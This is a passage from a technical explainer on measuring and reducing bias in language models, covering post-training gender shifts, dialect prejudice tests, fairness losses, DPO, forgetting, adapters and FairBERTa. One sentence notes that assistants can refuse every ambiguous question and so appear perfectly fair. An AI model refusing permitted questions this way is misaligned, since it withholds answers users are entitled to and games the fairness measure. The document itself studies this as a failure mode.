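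After supervised fine-tuning the score fell to 0.21, and after preference tuning it was 0.25. This looks like debiasing until one examines the separate sectors:

| Sector | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Protective service | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Administrative support | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
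| Healthcare support | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Post-training had moved most occupations toward women. Male-dominated sectors came closer to an even split, while sectors that had been nearly balanced became heavily female. The average distance from 50% fell because the base model had more male-dominated occupations than nearly balanced ones. As in Olmo 3, the jobs that people associate with men remained the least female. This average can therefore fall even when a model's stereotypes about care work and office work get stronger.

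The cause of the shift is unclear. Thaler and colleagues point to the post-training data. The supervised fine-tuning examples were 61% male and 39% female, which was more balanced than the corpus, and the accepted answers in the preference data were less skewed than the rejected ones. Counts alone can't explain the shift, because a model that matched a 61% male share would not write mostly about women. Preference tuning could overshoot, since it pushes a model away from the rejected answers as well as toward the accepted ones. In the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, Gadhia and colleagues found only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations they studied were male. Neither finding explains the size of the change. Developers can't predict this kind of shift by counting words in the post-training data, so they have to measure the model's output.

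### Swapping the base model and the instruction data

All of these studies compare a model with its own earlier versions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) instead separated the influence of the base model from that of the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination. Models that share a base should have similar biases if bias comes from pre-training, while models that share instruction data should if it comes from that data.

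The study concerns cognitive biases, which are errors of reasoning rather than prejudices about social groups. In the framing effect, for example, a model prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". A few of the 32 biases, such as stereotyping, are partly social, but the results mostly describe how models reason and may not apply to gender or racial bias.

The researchers represented each fine-tuned model by its 32 bias scores and used the silhouette score to test which grouping fitted the results better. The silhouette score compares a model's distance from members of its own group with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means the groups are perfectly separate, and 0 means they overlap completely.

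| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The base model explains more than the instruction data, and the pattern held in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned in full. But 0.104 is a low score. Models with different bases were only 12% further apart than models with the same base, so most of the variation comes from something else. The two base models differ in architecture and size, and the grouping cannot separate these from the effect of the pre-training text. The main experiment also used LoRA, which may limit how far fine-tuning can move a model.

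The scores from before fine-tuning are just as important when assessing a checkpoint. On a test of whether a conclusion's believability affects judgements of valid arguments, the T5 base model scored −0.03 and OLMo 0.04, where 0 means no bias. After each model's original instruction tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the models' instruction-tuning data, most T5 versions still had positive scores and most OLMo versions negative ones. They interpret this as a latent bias from pre-training that fine-tuning brings out. Whether or not they are right, a model that shows almost no bias on a test can show much more after instruction tuning.

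### Prejudice that appears through dialect

Some biases are hard to find because they do not appear when a prompt names the group. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the matched-guise test from sociolinguistics, in which people judge speakers who say the same thing in different accents. The adapted test gives a language model a text in African American English or Standard American English and asks it to describe the writer, without mentioning race.

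The score for each trait is the average of ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ is the trait's probability after the African American English text and p₂ is its probability after the other text in the pair. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the first text and 0.001 after the second, the score for that pair is ln 2, or 0.69. Hofmann and colleagues found that models associated African American English with more negative traits, even when the same models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the group was named. Larger models and models trained on human feedback did no better.

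Earlier work had tested finished models, which differ in many ways besides their use of human feedback. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) therefore did the post-training themselves, applying three preference-learning methods to Llama 3 8B with a public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. The base model associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. None of the methods changed this pattern much. Associations with the explicit names of racial groups changed more, although these measurements were noisy because there are few such names to test.

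Barnhart and colleagues also found that the order of training may matter. When they fine-tuned the model on instructions first, one of the preference methods changed its trait scores by an average of 0.053, compared with 0.175 without that step. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning makes bias more rigid. Meta's assistant version of Llama 3, which had far more post-training, was still biased. It showed a flatter pattern across favourable and unfavourable traits, but nearly all the traits were now more strongly associated with Standard American English.

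One possible reason is that post-training data contain little of the dialect, or that post-training tools undervalue it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, are about 4 percentage points less accurate on text in the dialect and often score other text higher. Training with such a reward model could reinforce the prejudice.

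The way a test presents its examples also affects how much prejudice it detects. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three post-trained models rated tweets on 12 traits, using 2,019 pairs that each expressed the same meaning in the two dialects. The ratings for the two dialects differed much more when the models saw both tweets together than when they rated each one alone. Most bias tests resemble the separate ratings, but an employer who uses a model to rank applicants is asking it to compare them.

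The gap was often even larger when the prompt named the dialect. Models were more positive, however, in the earlier finding about prompts that mention race. Developers may have trained their models to be careful when a prompt names a racial group, but not when it names a dialect.

### Measurements to take before treatment

A team can learn most of what it needs to know from a few inexpensive measurements that require no training. It can repeat them after debiasing to see what has changed.

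| Measurement | How to take it | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | Run the same test on a copy of the model with random weights | A test whose neutral score is not really 50% |
| Level and pattern | Generate texts without stating gender, and record the share of women in each occupation | An average that improves while some stereotypes get stronger |
| Indirect cues | Keep the meaning of an input but change the dialect or the name | Bias that is absent when the prompt names a group |
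| Direct comparison | Show two candidates together, in both orders | Bias that separate ratings understate |
| Base model and assistant | Run each test on both, if both are available | Bias that appears or changes during post-training |

Results for each type of bias matter more than the total. In OLMo 2 1B, the overall CrowS-Pairs score was the same at the end of mid-training and in the finished assistant, but the race score fell by 3.7 points and the nationality score rose by 4.6. Some of this is noise, since there are only 216 nationality pairs, but a total would also hide a real change. Yahia and colleagues also found that scores for each type of bias can vary widely between pre-training seeds, so measurements from one checkpoint should not be used to describe another.

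### Whether debiasing has to happen in pre-training

Yahia and colleagues conclude that "effective debiasing requires interventions during pre-training". Itzhak and colleagues say more cautiously that such interventions may help. The reasoning is that bias forms early and post-training does not remove it, so post-training is the wrong time to try to reduce it.

The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because the post-training in these studies was meant to make models more useful as assistants, not to reduce the bias in question. In effect, the weight λ on the fairness loss was 0. The studies therefore serve as an untreated control and can't show what a fairness loss would have done. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that their own preference data was meant to reduce harmful answers in general and did not specifically target how the model treats a dialect.

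The same reasoning would also count against pre-training. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 mixtures of pre-training data, none designed to reduce bias, and most of the bias remained in those models too. This does not show that changing the pre-training data cannot work. Bias that appears early is also not necessarily hard to remove later, since when a model learns something does not determine how easily further training can change it.

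There is some direct evidence that later training can reduce bias when that is its purpose. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned models to give a tweet in African American English the same trait scores they had given its Standard American English counterpart. This reduced the gap between the two dialects for some of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately. The large increase in female characters in Olmo 3 also suggests that post-training can considerably change what a model writes about gender, even if the developers did not intend it.

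The strongest support for treating bias earlier is that the improvement in that dialect experiment did not hold consistently when the models were given the two tweets side by side. Fine-tuning may have corrected the answers to one kind of question and left the underlying association intact. But the training examples, which were based on separate ratings, may also have been too narrow, and adding side-by-side examples might have helped. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to apply the same debiasing measure during pre-training and after it, then test both models on questions that neither was trained on.

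## Fine-tuning a pre-trained model with a fairness loss

Unlike ordinary post-training, fine-tuning with a fairness loss aims directly at bias. The developer makes five decisions, in this order:

1. which sentences to train on
2. which differences between groups to penalise
3. which weights may change
4. how much the penalty counts (λ)
5. when to stop.

Wang and Demberg (2024), in *A Parameter-Efficient Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Stereotypical Bias in Language Models*, went through all five to reduce gender bias in the smallest GPT-2. Their method is the main example here.

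### Choosing the text

Most fairness losses need pairs of sentences that differ only in the words naming a group. Wang and Demberg searched news commentary for sentences that contained both a gendered word and a neutral word with stereotyped associations, such as "programmer". They took the gendered words from a list of 222 pairs, such as "he" and "she", and the neutral words from a list of 209. They then swapped each gendered word for its counterpart, which gave them 13,995 sentence pairs. Yu, Jeoung and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients*, used only 240 pairs, all from the Winogender benchmark. A team that trains on Winogender has to test on a different benchmark.

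Swapping is harder with more than two groups. If a sentence mentions Christians and Muslims, a poorly written program could change both to "Jews", or change "Muslim" to "Jewish" in one place and to "Christian" in another. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) avoid this in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* by reassigning all the groups in a sentence at once. When a sentence mentions two of the three religions, there are five possible reassignments, and they sample two.

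### Equalising the probabilities of paired words

Wang and Demberg first rescale the probabilities of the two words in a pair so that they add up to 1. The penalty is the distance of the result from an even split, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

L_eq = ½ ln(0.5 / p₁) + ½ ln(0.5 / p₂), averaged over the pairs

Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.2 in a sentence about a doctor. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25, and the penalty is 0.144. If training brings the split to 0.55 and 0.45, the penalty falls to 0.005. Wang and Demberg gave this term a weight of 200, so the two penalties would add 28.8 and 1.0 to the loss. For comparison, the original GPT-2's language-modelling loss on their test text was about 3.4. The penalty therefore dominates training while the skew is large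 and matters less as the skew shrinks.

The penalty applies only at positions where the sentence so far contains a word from the neutral list but no gendered word, so it does not affect justified gendered predictions. A second version compares the probabilities of the two whole sentences to catch stereotypes that a phrase conveys but no single word does.

Another term works in the opposite direction, from the group to the neutral word. It compares the probabilities of all the listed neutral words after "he worked as a" (p₁) with those after "she worked as a" (p₂):

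L_neu = ½ KL(p₁ ‖ m) + ½ KL(p₂ ‖ m), where m = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

Wang and Demberg added the penalties one at a time to see what each contributed. On the part of StereoSet where the model fills a gap in a sentence, the stereotype score was 62.6 at first and 61.0 after training on the swapped text with no penalty. L_neu made almost no difference, the word-level L_eq brought the score to 57.3, and the sentence-level version brought it to 55.7. On the part where the model chooses a following sentence, however, the swapped text alone reduced the score from 57.8 to 54.7, and all the penalties together only brought it to 54.4. Most of this second improvement therefore came from the swapped text, which a comparison with only the original GPT-2 would not have shown.

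### Removing a group direction

A second kind of penalty acts on the numbers inside the model instead of its output. Let h_w be the model's representation of a neutral word w, and let g be a vector of length 1 that points from the typical representation of male words to that of female words. The simplest version of the penalty is

L_dir = (g · h_w)², averaged over the neutral words

The product g · h_w measures how far the word's vector points along g, in either direction. If it is 0.6 for "nurse" and −0.6 for "carpenter", each word adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the fairness loss. A word whose vector is at right angles to g adds nothing.

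Kaneko and Bollegala proposed a loss of this type in 2021, but it has done poorly in later comparisons. In Wang and Demberg's tests on GPT-2, it lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 56.9 to 54.2 but left the gap-filling StereoSet score unchanged. Yu and colleagues found that it raised the StereoSet score of one version of BERT from 56.9 to 62.4. One likely reason is that a model encodes gender in more ways than a single direction can capture, so the loss hides some of the bias without removing it.

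### Preference tuning towards the unstereotyped answer

For assistants, the usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) takes its pairs from StereoSet. In one pair, which follows a sentence about a physicist getting ready for work, the preferred continuation describes a young woman and the rejected one an older white man. In *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the rejected text is a biased sentence generated by a model, and the preferred text is a version edited by a person.

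For each answer y to a prompt x, let r(y) = ln[p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)], where p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under the original. The loss is

L_DPO = −ln σ(β · [r(preferred) − r(rejected)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Before training, both values of r are 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the two values of r differ by ln 4, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626. A larger β makes the loss level off after a smaller change, which keeps the model closer to the original.

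The loss depends only on the difference. It would also be 0.626 if the preferred answer became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, so DPO can lower its loss while making both answers less likely. This may have happened in Mahesh (2025). *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe workers with at least one word about agency, such as "ambitious", and one about warmth, such as "caring". After supervised fine-tuning, 99.9% of sentences contained both kinds of word, compared with about 4.5% after DPO. Two-thirds of the sentences after DPO contained neither.

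Mahesh concludes that preference learning cannot teach a requirement to include two things at once, but the experiment is narrower than that. Success meant using words from a list of 20, the supervised examples were templates filled with those words, and the supervised runs used four times the learning rate. The result is a good reason not to use DPO alone when every answer must contain particular content, but it doesn't show that DPO fails to reduce stereotypes.

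Training on pairs like the one about the physicist also rewards the anti-stereotyped answer every time, so it can overcorrect in the same way as one-sided CDA.

### What a small training set can erase

Fine-tuning a pre-trained model to reduce bias can make it forget some of what it learned, because the debiasing set is tiny and narrow compared with the original training text. A model that starts from random weights avoids this risk because it has not learned anything yet. Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured this loss in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. RoBERTa was originally trained on 160 GB of text, and they continued its pre-training on 6.1 GB of sentences about professions, each with a gender-swapped copy. They then fine-tuned the model on the tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language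 tests. They compared two debiasing methods. One updates every weight, and the other, their own, freezes the model and learns only new input vectors for the names of professions.

| Test | Original RoBERTa | All weights updated | Only new profession vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender (accuracy) | 50.9 | 57.3 | 64.5 |
| GLUE average | 86.5 | 80.2 | 83.3 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 64.1 | 38.9 | 50.5 |
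| Inference between sentences, small training set | 78.4 | 60.2 | 68.7 |
| Inference between sentences, large training set | 87.7 | 87.2 | 87.7 |

The last two rows test nearly the same skill. The model can relearn what it has lost when a task has a large training set, so a team that checks only such tasks will miss most of the forgetting. The damage can occur even with familiar text, since the sentences came from Wikipedia, which was already in RoBERTa's pre-training data.

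Fatemi and colleagues did not fine-tune on unswapped text, so their table can't separate the effect of swapping from the effect of training on a narrow corpus. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*. They fine-tuned BERT on news sentences with the gendered words swapped, on the same kind of sentences unswapped, and on sentences with no gendered words. The swapped and unswapped sentences caused about the same amount of forgetting, which suggests that swapping itself does little harm.

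Training on the sentences without gendered words caused the most forgetting. Surprisingly, it also brought BERT's StereoSet score to the ideal 50 and then pushed it towards the opposite stereotype, although those sentences could not have taught the model anything about gender. In Llama 3.2 1B, the three kinds of text had similar effects. Further training on almost anything may therefore improve a bias score, so an untreated control is essential when fine-tuning a pre-trained model.

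### Keeping the model close to the original

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes it costly to change the weights that matter most to what the model already does:

L = L_LM + λ · L_fair + (μ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value in the original model, and μ sets the strength of the protection. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the model's predictions depend on that weight. To find it, the developer runs the original model on text like its pre-training data, calculates how much a small change in each weight would alter the text's log-probability, and averages the squares of those sensitivities.

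Suppose two weights each move by 0.1, and their F values are 4 and 0.01. With μ = 1, the first change adds 0.02 to the penalty and the second adds 0.00005, so training will mostly change the second weight. Park, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Never Too Late to Learn*, applied EWC to gender bias in coreference resolution. Related work used EWC to correct shortcuts that fact-checking models had learned from their training data, with less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. However, EWC's effect can weaken in large pre-trained models.

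EWC has two drawbacks for debiasing. First, it needs text like the original training data, which most developers do not release. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes a similar method that needs less computation, uses substitute text, and estimates importance only for the added LoRA weights. Second, F measures how much each weight matters for predicting ordinary text, and stereotypes help with that, so EWC will also protect a weight that matters because it links "nurse" to "she".

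A drift penalty compares predictions instead of weights. It adds μ · KL(p₀ ‖ p), where p₀ and p are the original and current models' probabilities for the next word. Liu and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind at three strengths. In BERT, it did not reduce forgetting. In Llama, it limited the damage but also stopped the model from learning the fairness objective. Even then, perplexity rose from 19 to 40. (Perplexity is e raised to the average language-modelling loss, so a value of 19 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely words.)

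These were severe tests, with up to 400 passes over 10,000 sentences, and a drift penalty might have worked in a shorter run. It would also make sense to apply the penalty only to text unrelated to the groups, where it would not directly oppose the fairness loss. Liu and colleagues did not test this in their experiments.

### Training only some of the weights

Another way to limit forgetting is to freeze the original model and train a small number of added weights. Adapter tuning inserts small layers into the network. Prefix tuning adds trainable vectors that every layer can attend to, as if they came from extra words before the text. Prompt tuning adds them only at the input. In 2023, Xie and Lukasiewicz compared all three with full fine-tuning, using Wikipedia text with gendered words swapped and no separate fairness loss. The table gives averages over five runs.

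| Model and method | Weights trained | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | – | 57.3 | 60.3 | 5.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 109.5 million | 56.1 | 56.4 | 5.5 |
| Adapter | 304,320 | 51.7 | 56.0 | 4.9 |
| Prefix | 294,912 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 4.4 |
| Prompt | 12,288 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2, original | – | 56.9 | 62.7 | 29.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 124.4 million | 55.9 | 61.9 | 81.8 |
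| Adapter | 304,320 | 52.3 | 60.3 | 35.3 |
| Prefix | 294,912 | 54.7 | 61.4 | 31.4 |
| Prompt | 12,288 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 30.6 |

Adapters reduced bias most in both models while training less than 0.3% as many weights as full fine-tuning. Time and memory fell by much less, because each training step still has to run through the whole network. Full fine-tuning of BERT took about six hours and 19 GB of memory, while the other methods took four to five hours and 12 to 17 GB.

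Freezing the original weights did not fully preserve BERT's factual recall, either. On one test, the right answer was among BERT's top ten guesses for 28.7% of questions before fine-tuning, 22.0% after fine-tuning with adapters and 21.4% after full fine-tuning. On another, the score fell more with adapters (from 56.9% to 51.7%) than with full fine-tuning (to 53.7%). The frozen weights still hold the facts, but the added layers change how the model uses them. A developer can still recover the original model exactly by removing the adapter.

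Other methods train only some of the existing weights. Yu and colleagues divide BERT's weights into about 114,000 groups. For each pair of sentences, they calculate two changes to every group, one that would make "he" more likely and one that would make "she" more likely. The groups where the two changes differ most in direction are probably involved in choosing a gender, so training updates only those. In one version of BERT, updating 3,000 groups lowered the language modelling score by 3.6 points, while updating every weight lowered it by 27.7.

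*I CAN Debias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's behaviour to choose which weights to fine-tune. It compares ten questions that the model answered with a stereotype and ten that it answered without one, and looks for parts of the attention layers that respond consistently within each set but differently between them. These parts hold less than 2% of the weights in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning only these parts made answers fairer and preserved general abilities.

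### Setting λ and deciding when to stop

Wang and Demberg fixed the weight of the language-modelling loss at 1 and searched for the best weights for the other losses. With prefix tuning, the best values were 50 for L_neu, 200 for the word-level L_eq and 250 for the sentence-level version. When they trained all the model's parameters instead, the best values were 200, 150 and 200. They reused the prefix-tuning values on Llama 2 7B without a new search. The average language modelling score on the next-sentence part of StereoSet fell from 94.7 to 79.2, and the worst runs were close to random, so published loss weights are only a starting point for a new search.

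A practical way for the developer to choose λ is to measure the unweighted penalty on the original model and start with a value that makes the weighted penalty about as large as the language-modelling loss. The developer then tries values several times larger and smaller, along with λ = 0, and keeps the smallest one that reaches the target.

Stopping when the bias score is closest to 50 is risky because scores fluctuate from one pass through the data to the next, so the closest score is partly luck. Yu and colleagues stopped this way, using gender and profession items from half of StereoSet. Their RoBERTa model came within 1.6 points of 50 on those items but scored 57.0 on the other half, which also included race and religion. Xie and Lukasiewicz instead chose settings by language-modelling loss on held-out swapped text, and Wang and Demberg used StereoSet's combined score. An even better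 approach is to decide in advance how much ability the model may lose, stop at the earliest checkpoint that stays within that limit and meets the bias target, and only then run the final test.

### How current methods compare

BiasFreeBench compares four kinds of training with four kinds of prompt on seven models. Its main score is the percentage of answers to ambiguous BBQ questions in which the model goes against the stereotype or declines to choose. The table shows four of the models. A task vector is the change in weights from training a copy of the model to be biased. The developer subtracts this change from the original model's weights. The self-reflection prompt asks the model to check its first answer for bias and answer again.

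| Model | Untreated | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Task vector | Self-reflection prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4 | 52.1 | 58.6 | 82.8 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.2 | 81.2 | 85.9 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.3 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 64.6 | 58.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.3 | 40.3 | 45.9 | 47.3 | 91.3 | 92.0 |

DPO helped four of the six models that Xu and colleagues trained, by 5 to 7 points, while supervised fine-tuning helped almost none. On a second benchmark, which used longer conversations, DPO improved all six. It also left general abilities nearly unchanged. The task vector produced large gains, but it lowered Llama's accuracy on COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects, from 94% to 60%, not far above chance.

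A high score can come from over-correction. The prompt names only the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers, so a model that chose between them at random would score 50, and one that always chose the anti-stereotyped answer would score 100.

Prompts also did better than training in two other comparisons. Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2025), in *The Gaps between Fine Tuning and In-context Learning in Bias Evaluation*, compared the methods at equal levels of bias reduction and found that fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other tasks more, even with adapters. Their eight models had only 61 to 256 million parameters. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, compared their methods with eleven earlier ones, including Wang and Demberg's, on models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on 500 examples of reasoning away a stereotype gave modest gains. Having the model revise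 its own answer by the same steps worked much better. Revision alone gave the best results on the two larger models, while training plus revision did best on the smallest.

This is strong evidence that a developer who controls the prompt should try prompting first. However, revision makes the model generate each answer twice, and a user of downloadable weights can leave out the debiasing prompt. Zhang and colleagues also found that a prompting method made Mistral's results 15.9% worse when users tried to bypass its safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning instead made results 1.4% to 4.5% worse on open-ended questions about fairness.

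### Signs of a failed run

Lost language ability shows up as higher perplexity, lower scores on tasks with little training data, or odd text. Perplexity alone can mislead. It rose from 30.2 to 46.8 in Wang and Demberg's model, but they had trained the model on news and measured perplexity on Wikipedia. Human raters found the model's sentences nearly as clear as the original's (3.50 against 3.67 out of 5), though the raters agreed only slightly. But in 100 generated sentences, the model made 12 errors such as calling a man "her", compared with 7 before debiasing.

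A bias score can also improve because the model has become worse at modelling language. In each row below, the stereotype score moved towards 50 while the language modelling score, for which chance is also 50, fell sharply.

| Model and treatment | Stereotype score | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with a random, untrained prefix | 57.8 → 52.7 | 86.4 → 74.7 |
| BERT, unlearning applied to all weights | 56.9 → 51.3 | 87.3 → 59.6 |
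| BERT with Auto-Debias, an earlier fairness loss | 56.9 → 53.0 | 87.3 → 50.7 |

The first row comes from Wang and Demberg and the others from Yu and colleagues. The untrained prefix contains no information about gender, yet it produced a better stereotype score on this test than Wang and Demberg's finished method.

When a penalty covers only listed words, stereotypes move to parts of the text that the list doesn't cover. Wang and Demberg's model assigned occupations to men and women almost equally, but it still introduced some women through their husbands or as victims of assault, which are stereotypes that no single word expresses. Testing on occupations left out of the training list shows whether the effect extends beyond the list, and reading freely generated text can reveal stereotypes that this test misses. Poor lists can also make bias worse. Xie and Lukasiewicz had shorter and more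 ambiguous word lists for religion than for gender, and after prompt tuning on text with the listed words swapped, BERT's religion score on CrowS-Pairs rose from 62.9 to 83.1.

Assistants can also fail by refusing every question, which looks like perfect fairness when the questions are ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues therefore also include questions that the model should answer, as Yamamoto and colleagues do in their Japanese test.

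## Training from scratch or from partway through pre-training

A developer who starts from random weights can change the training text, the loss function, or both. The developer has no original model to preserve or to use as a baseline. Measuring the effect of the debiasing therefore requires training a control model without the debiasing from scratch too, which roughly doubles the compute needed.

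A developer who starts from a checkpoint partway through pre-training can make the same changes to the remaining steps. If the original run continued from that checkpoint on unaltered data, the finished original model is the control, so the developer doesn't need to train one.

### Fairness losses before public pre-trained models

In 2019, training from scratch with a fairness loss was still an ordinary thing to do. Many language models were small recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, and a researcher could train one on a few million words. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, trained such a network on three corpora, with a penalty on the word vectors as the network learned them:

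L_B = λ · ‖NB‖²

Each row of N is the vector of a neutral word, and each column of B is a gender direction. The product NB measures how far each neutral word points along each direction, and the penalty is the sum of the squares of these values. This is the group-direction loss from the previous section with several directions instead of one. Bordia and Bowman found the directions by taking the differences between the vectors of pairs such as "man" and "woman" and keeping the directions that explained half of the variation. Random weights contain no gender direction, so Bordia and Bowman had to recalculate B throughout training as the vectors changed.

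They then had each network generate a million words and scored every word by how much more often it appeared near female words than near male ones. Their main measure, β, is the slope that relates these scores to the words' scores in the training text. It is 0 if the network reproduces none of the training text's pattern and 1 if it reproduces all of it.

| Corpus | β without the penalty | Lowest β, and its λ | β at λ = 1 | Perplexity in the same three cases |
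|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.40 | 0.31 (λ = 0.01) | 0.38 | 62.6, 62.8, 62.6 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.29 | 0.20 (λ = 0.01) | 0.27 | 67.7, 67.8, 69.6 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.22 | 0.14 (λ = 0.5) | 0.21 | 118.0, 116.2, 120.6 |

A stronger penalty helped only up to a point, after which most of the gain disappeared. Bordia and Bowman think the network became unstable. The best λ for one corpus was 50 times the best λ for the others, so a developer who trains from scratch still has to search for λ, and each trial is a full training run. They also penalised only the vectors that represent input words, so bias could remain in the vectors used to predict words. Penalising both sets raised perplexity much more.

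Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, penalised the predictions instead:

L_B = (1/G) · Σᵢ |ln(p(fᵢ) / p(mᵢ))|

Here fᵢ and mᵢ are the two words of a pair, such as "actress" and "actor", and G is the number of pairs. The table compares this loss with other treatments of the same network. The second column is the average size of ln(p(f)/p(m)) after openings such as "The doctor is a". The third measures how unevenly neutral words appear near male and female words in generated text.

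| Treatment | Gap after an occupation | Bias in generated text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.447 | 0.531 | 117.8 |
| Bordia and Bowman's penalty | 1.861 | 0.381 | 114.4 |
| CDA | 0.703 | 0.208 | 118.0 |
| Prediction loss, λ = 1 | 0.000 | 0.218 | 121.0 |
| Prediction loss, λ = 0.5, with CDA | 0.000 | 0.205 | 118.0 |

A gap of 1.447 means that one word of a pair was typically about four times as probable as the other. The loss reduced the gap to zero, but this is weak evidence of success because the gap is almost exactly what the loss minimises. CDA did slightly better than the loss on generated text, which is a fairer test. The loss also applied at every position, including those where the sentence had already revealed someone's gender. The team left a context-sensitive version for future work.

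The network was trained on text that CDA had perfectly balanced, yet it still typically made one word of a pair twice as probable as the other. Qian, Muaz and colleagues conclude that balancing the data is not enough. But some of the remaining bias may have come from the starting point, because the network did not start entirely from random weights. It began with GloVe, a public set of word vectors trained on other text that CDA had not balanced.

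Debiasing experiments that trained a model from scratch became rare once anyone could download BERT. Qian, Muaz and colleagues trained on about 8 million tokens, while BERT's corpus had about 3 billion. Not many people would still use a model trained on so little text, and few groups could afford to pre-train BERT again.

Some researchers who wanted to train from scratch used older kinds of model. In *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) argue that fine-tuning "necessarily invites interference from the pre-trained model", which makes it hard to tell what the model learned from the new text. They lacked the resources to pre-train a large language model, so they trained Word2Vec, which learns a single vector for each word, on 250 million tokens. In one version of the corpus, they replaced "he" and "she" with "they", and words like "fireman" with neutral ones like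 "firefighter".

On a test of how strongly male and female words are associated with stereotyped professions, training on the rewritten text lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.76. Editing the finished vectors to remove a gender direction lowered it to 0.19, but made the words' original gender leaning easier to recover. Bartl and Leavy tested this by having a program sort the most gendered words into two clusters. The clusters matched the original leaning with 66% accuracy for the untreated vectors and 93% after the edit. Accuracy after training on the rewritten text was 64%, only slightly lower than for the untreated vectors.

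### FairBERTa: pre-training on a rewritten corpus

The best-known attempt to debias a BERT-style model from scratch is FairBERTa, by Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*. They paid crowdworkers to rewrite 98,583 passages so that a person in each passage belonged to a different demographic group. They then trained a model, the perturber, to do the same. The perturber handles cases that simple rules can't, such as whether "her" should become "him" or "his", and it can change race and age as well as gender.

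To prepare the corpus, the team repeated four steps:

1. Take a passage of 256 tokens and find the demographic words in it.
2. Pick one of these words and a new group at random.
3. Have the perturber rewrite the passage for the new group, including the related pronouns and names.
4. Put the new passage in place of the old one.

Each new passage replaces an old one, so the corpus stays the same size, unlike with CDA. The team trained models with RoBERTa's architecture for 500,000 steps on 256 GPUs, using either 16 GB or 160 GB of text. In the table, lower scores are better, except for CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is neutral. HolisticBias measures how often a model treats descriptions of different groups significantly differently. The association tests measure stereotyped links between word or sentence vectors.

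| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, HolisticBias | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| Gender, CrowS-Pairs | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Race, HolisticBias | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Race, CrowS-Pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
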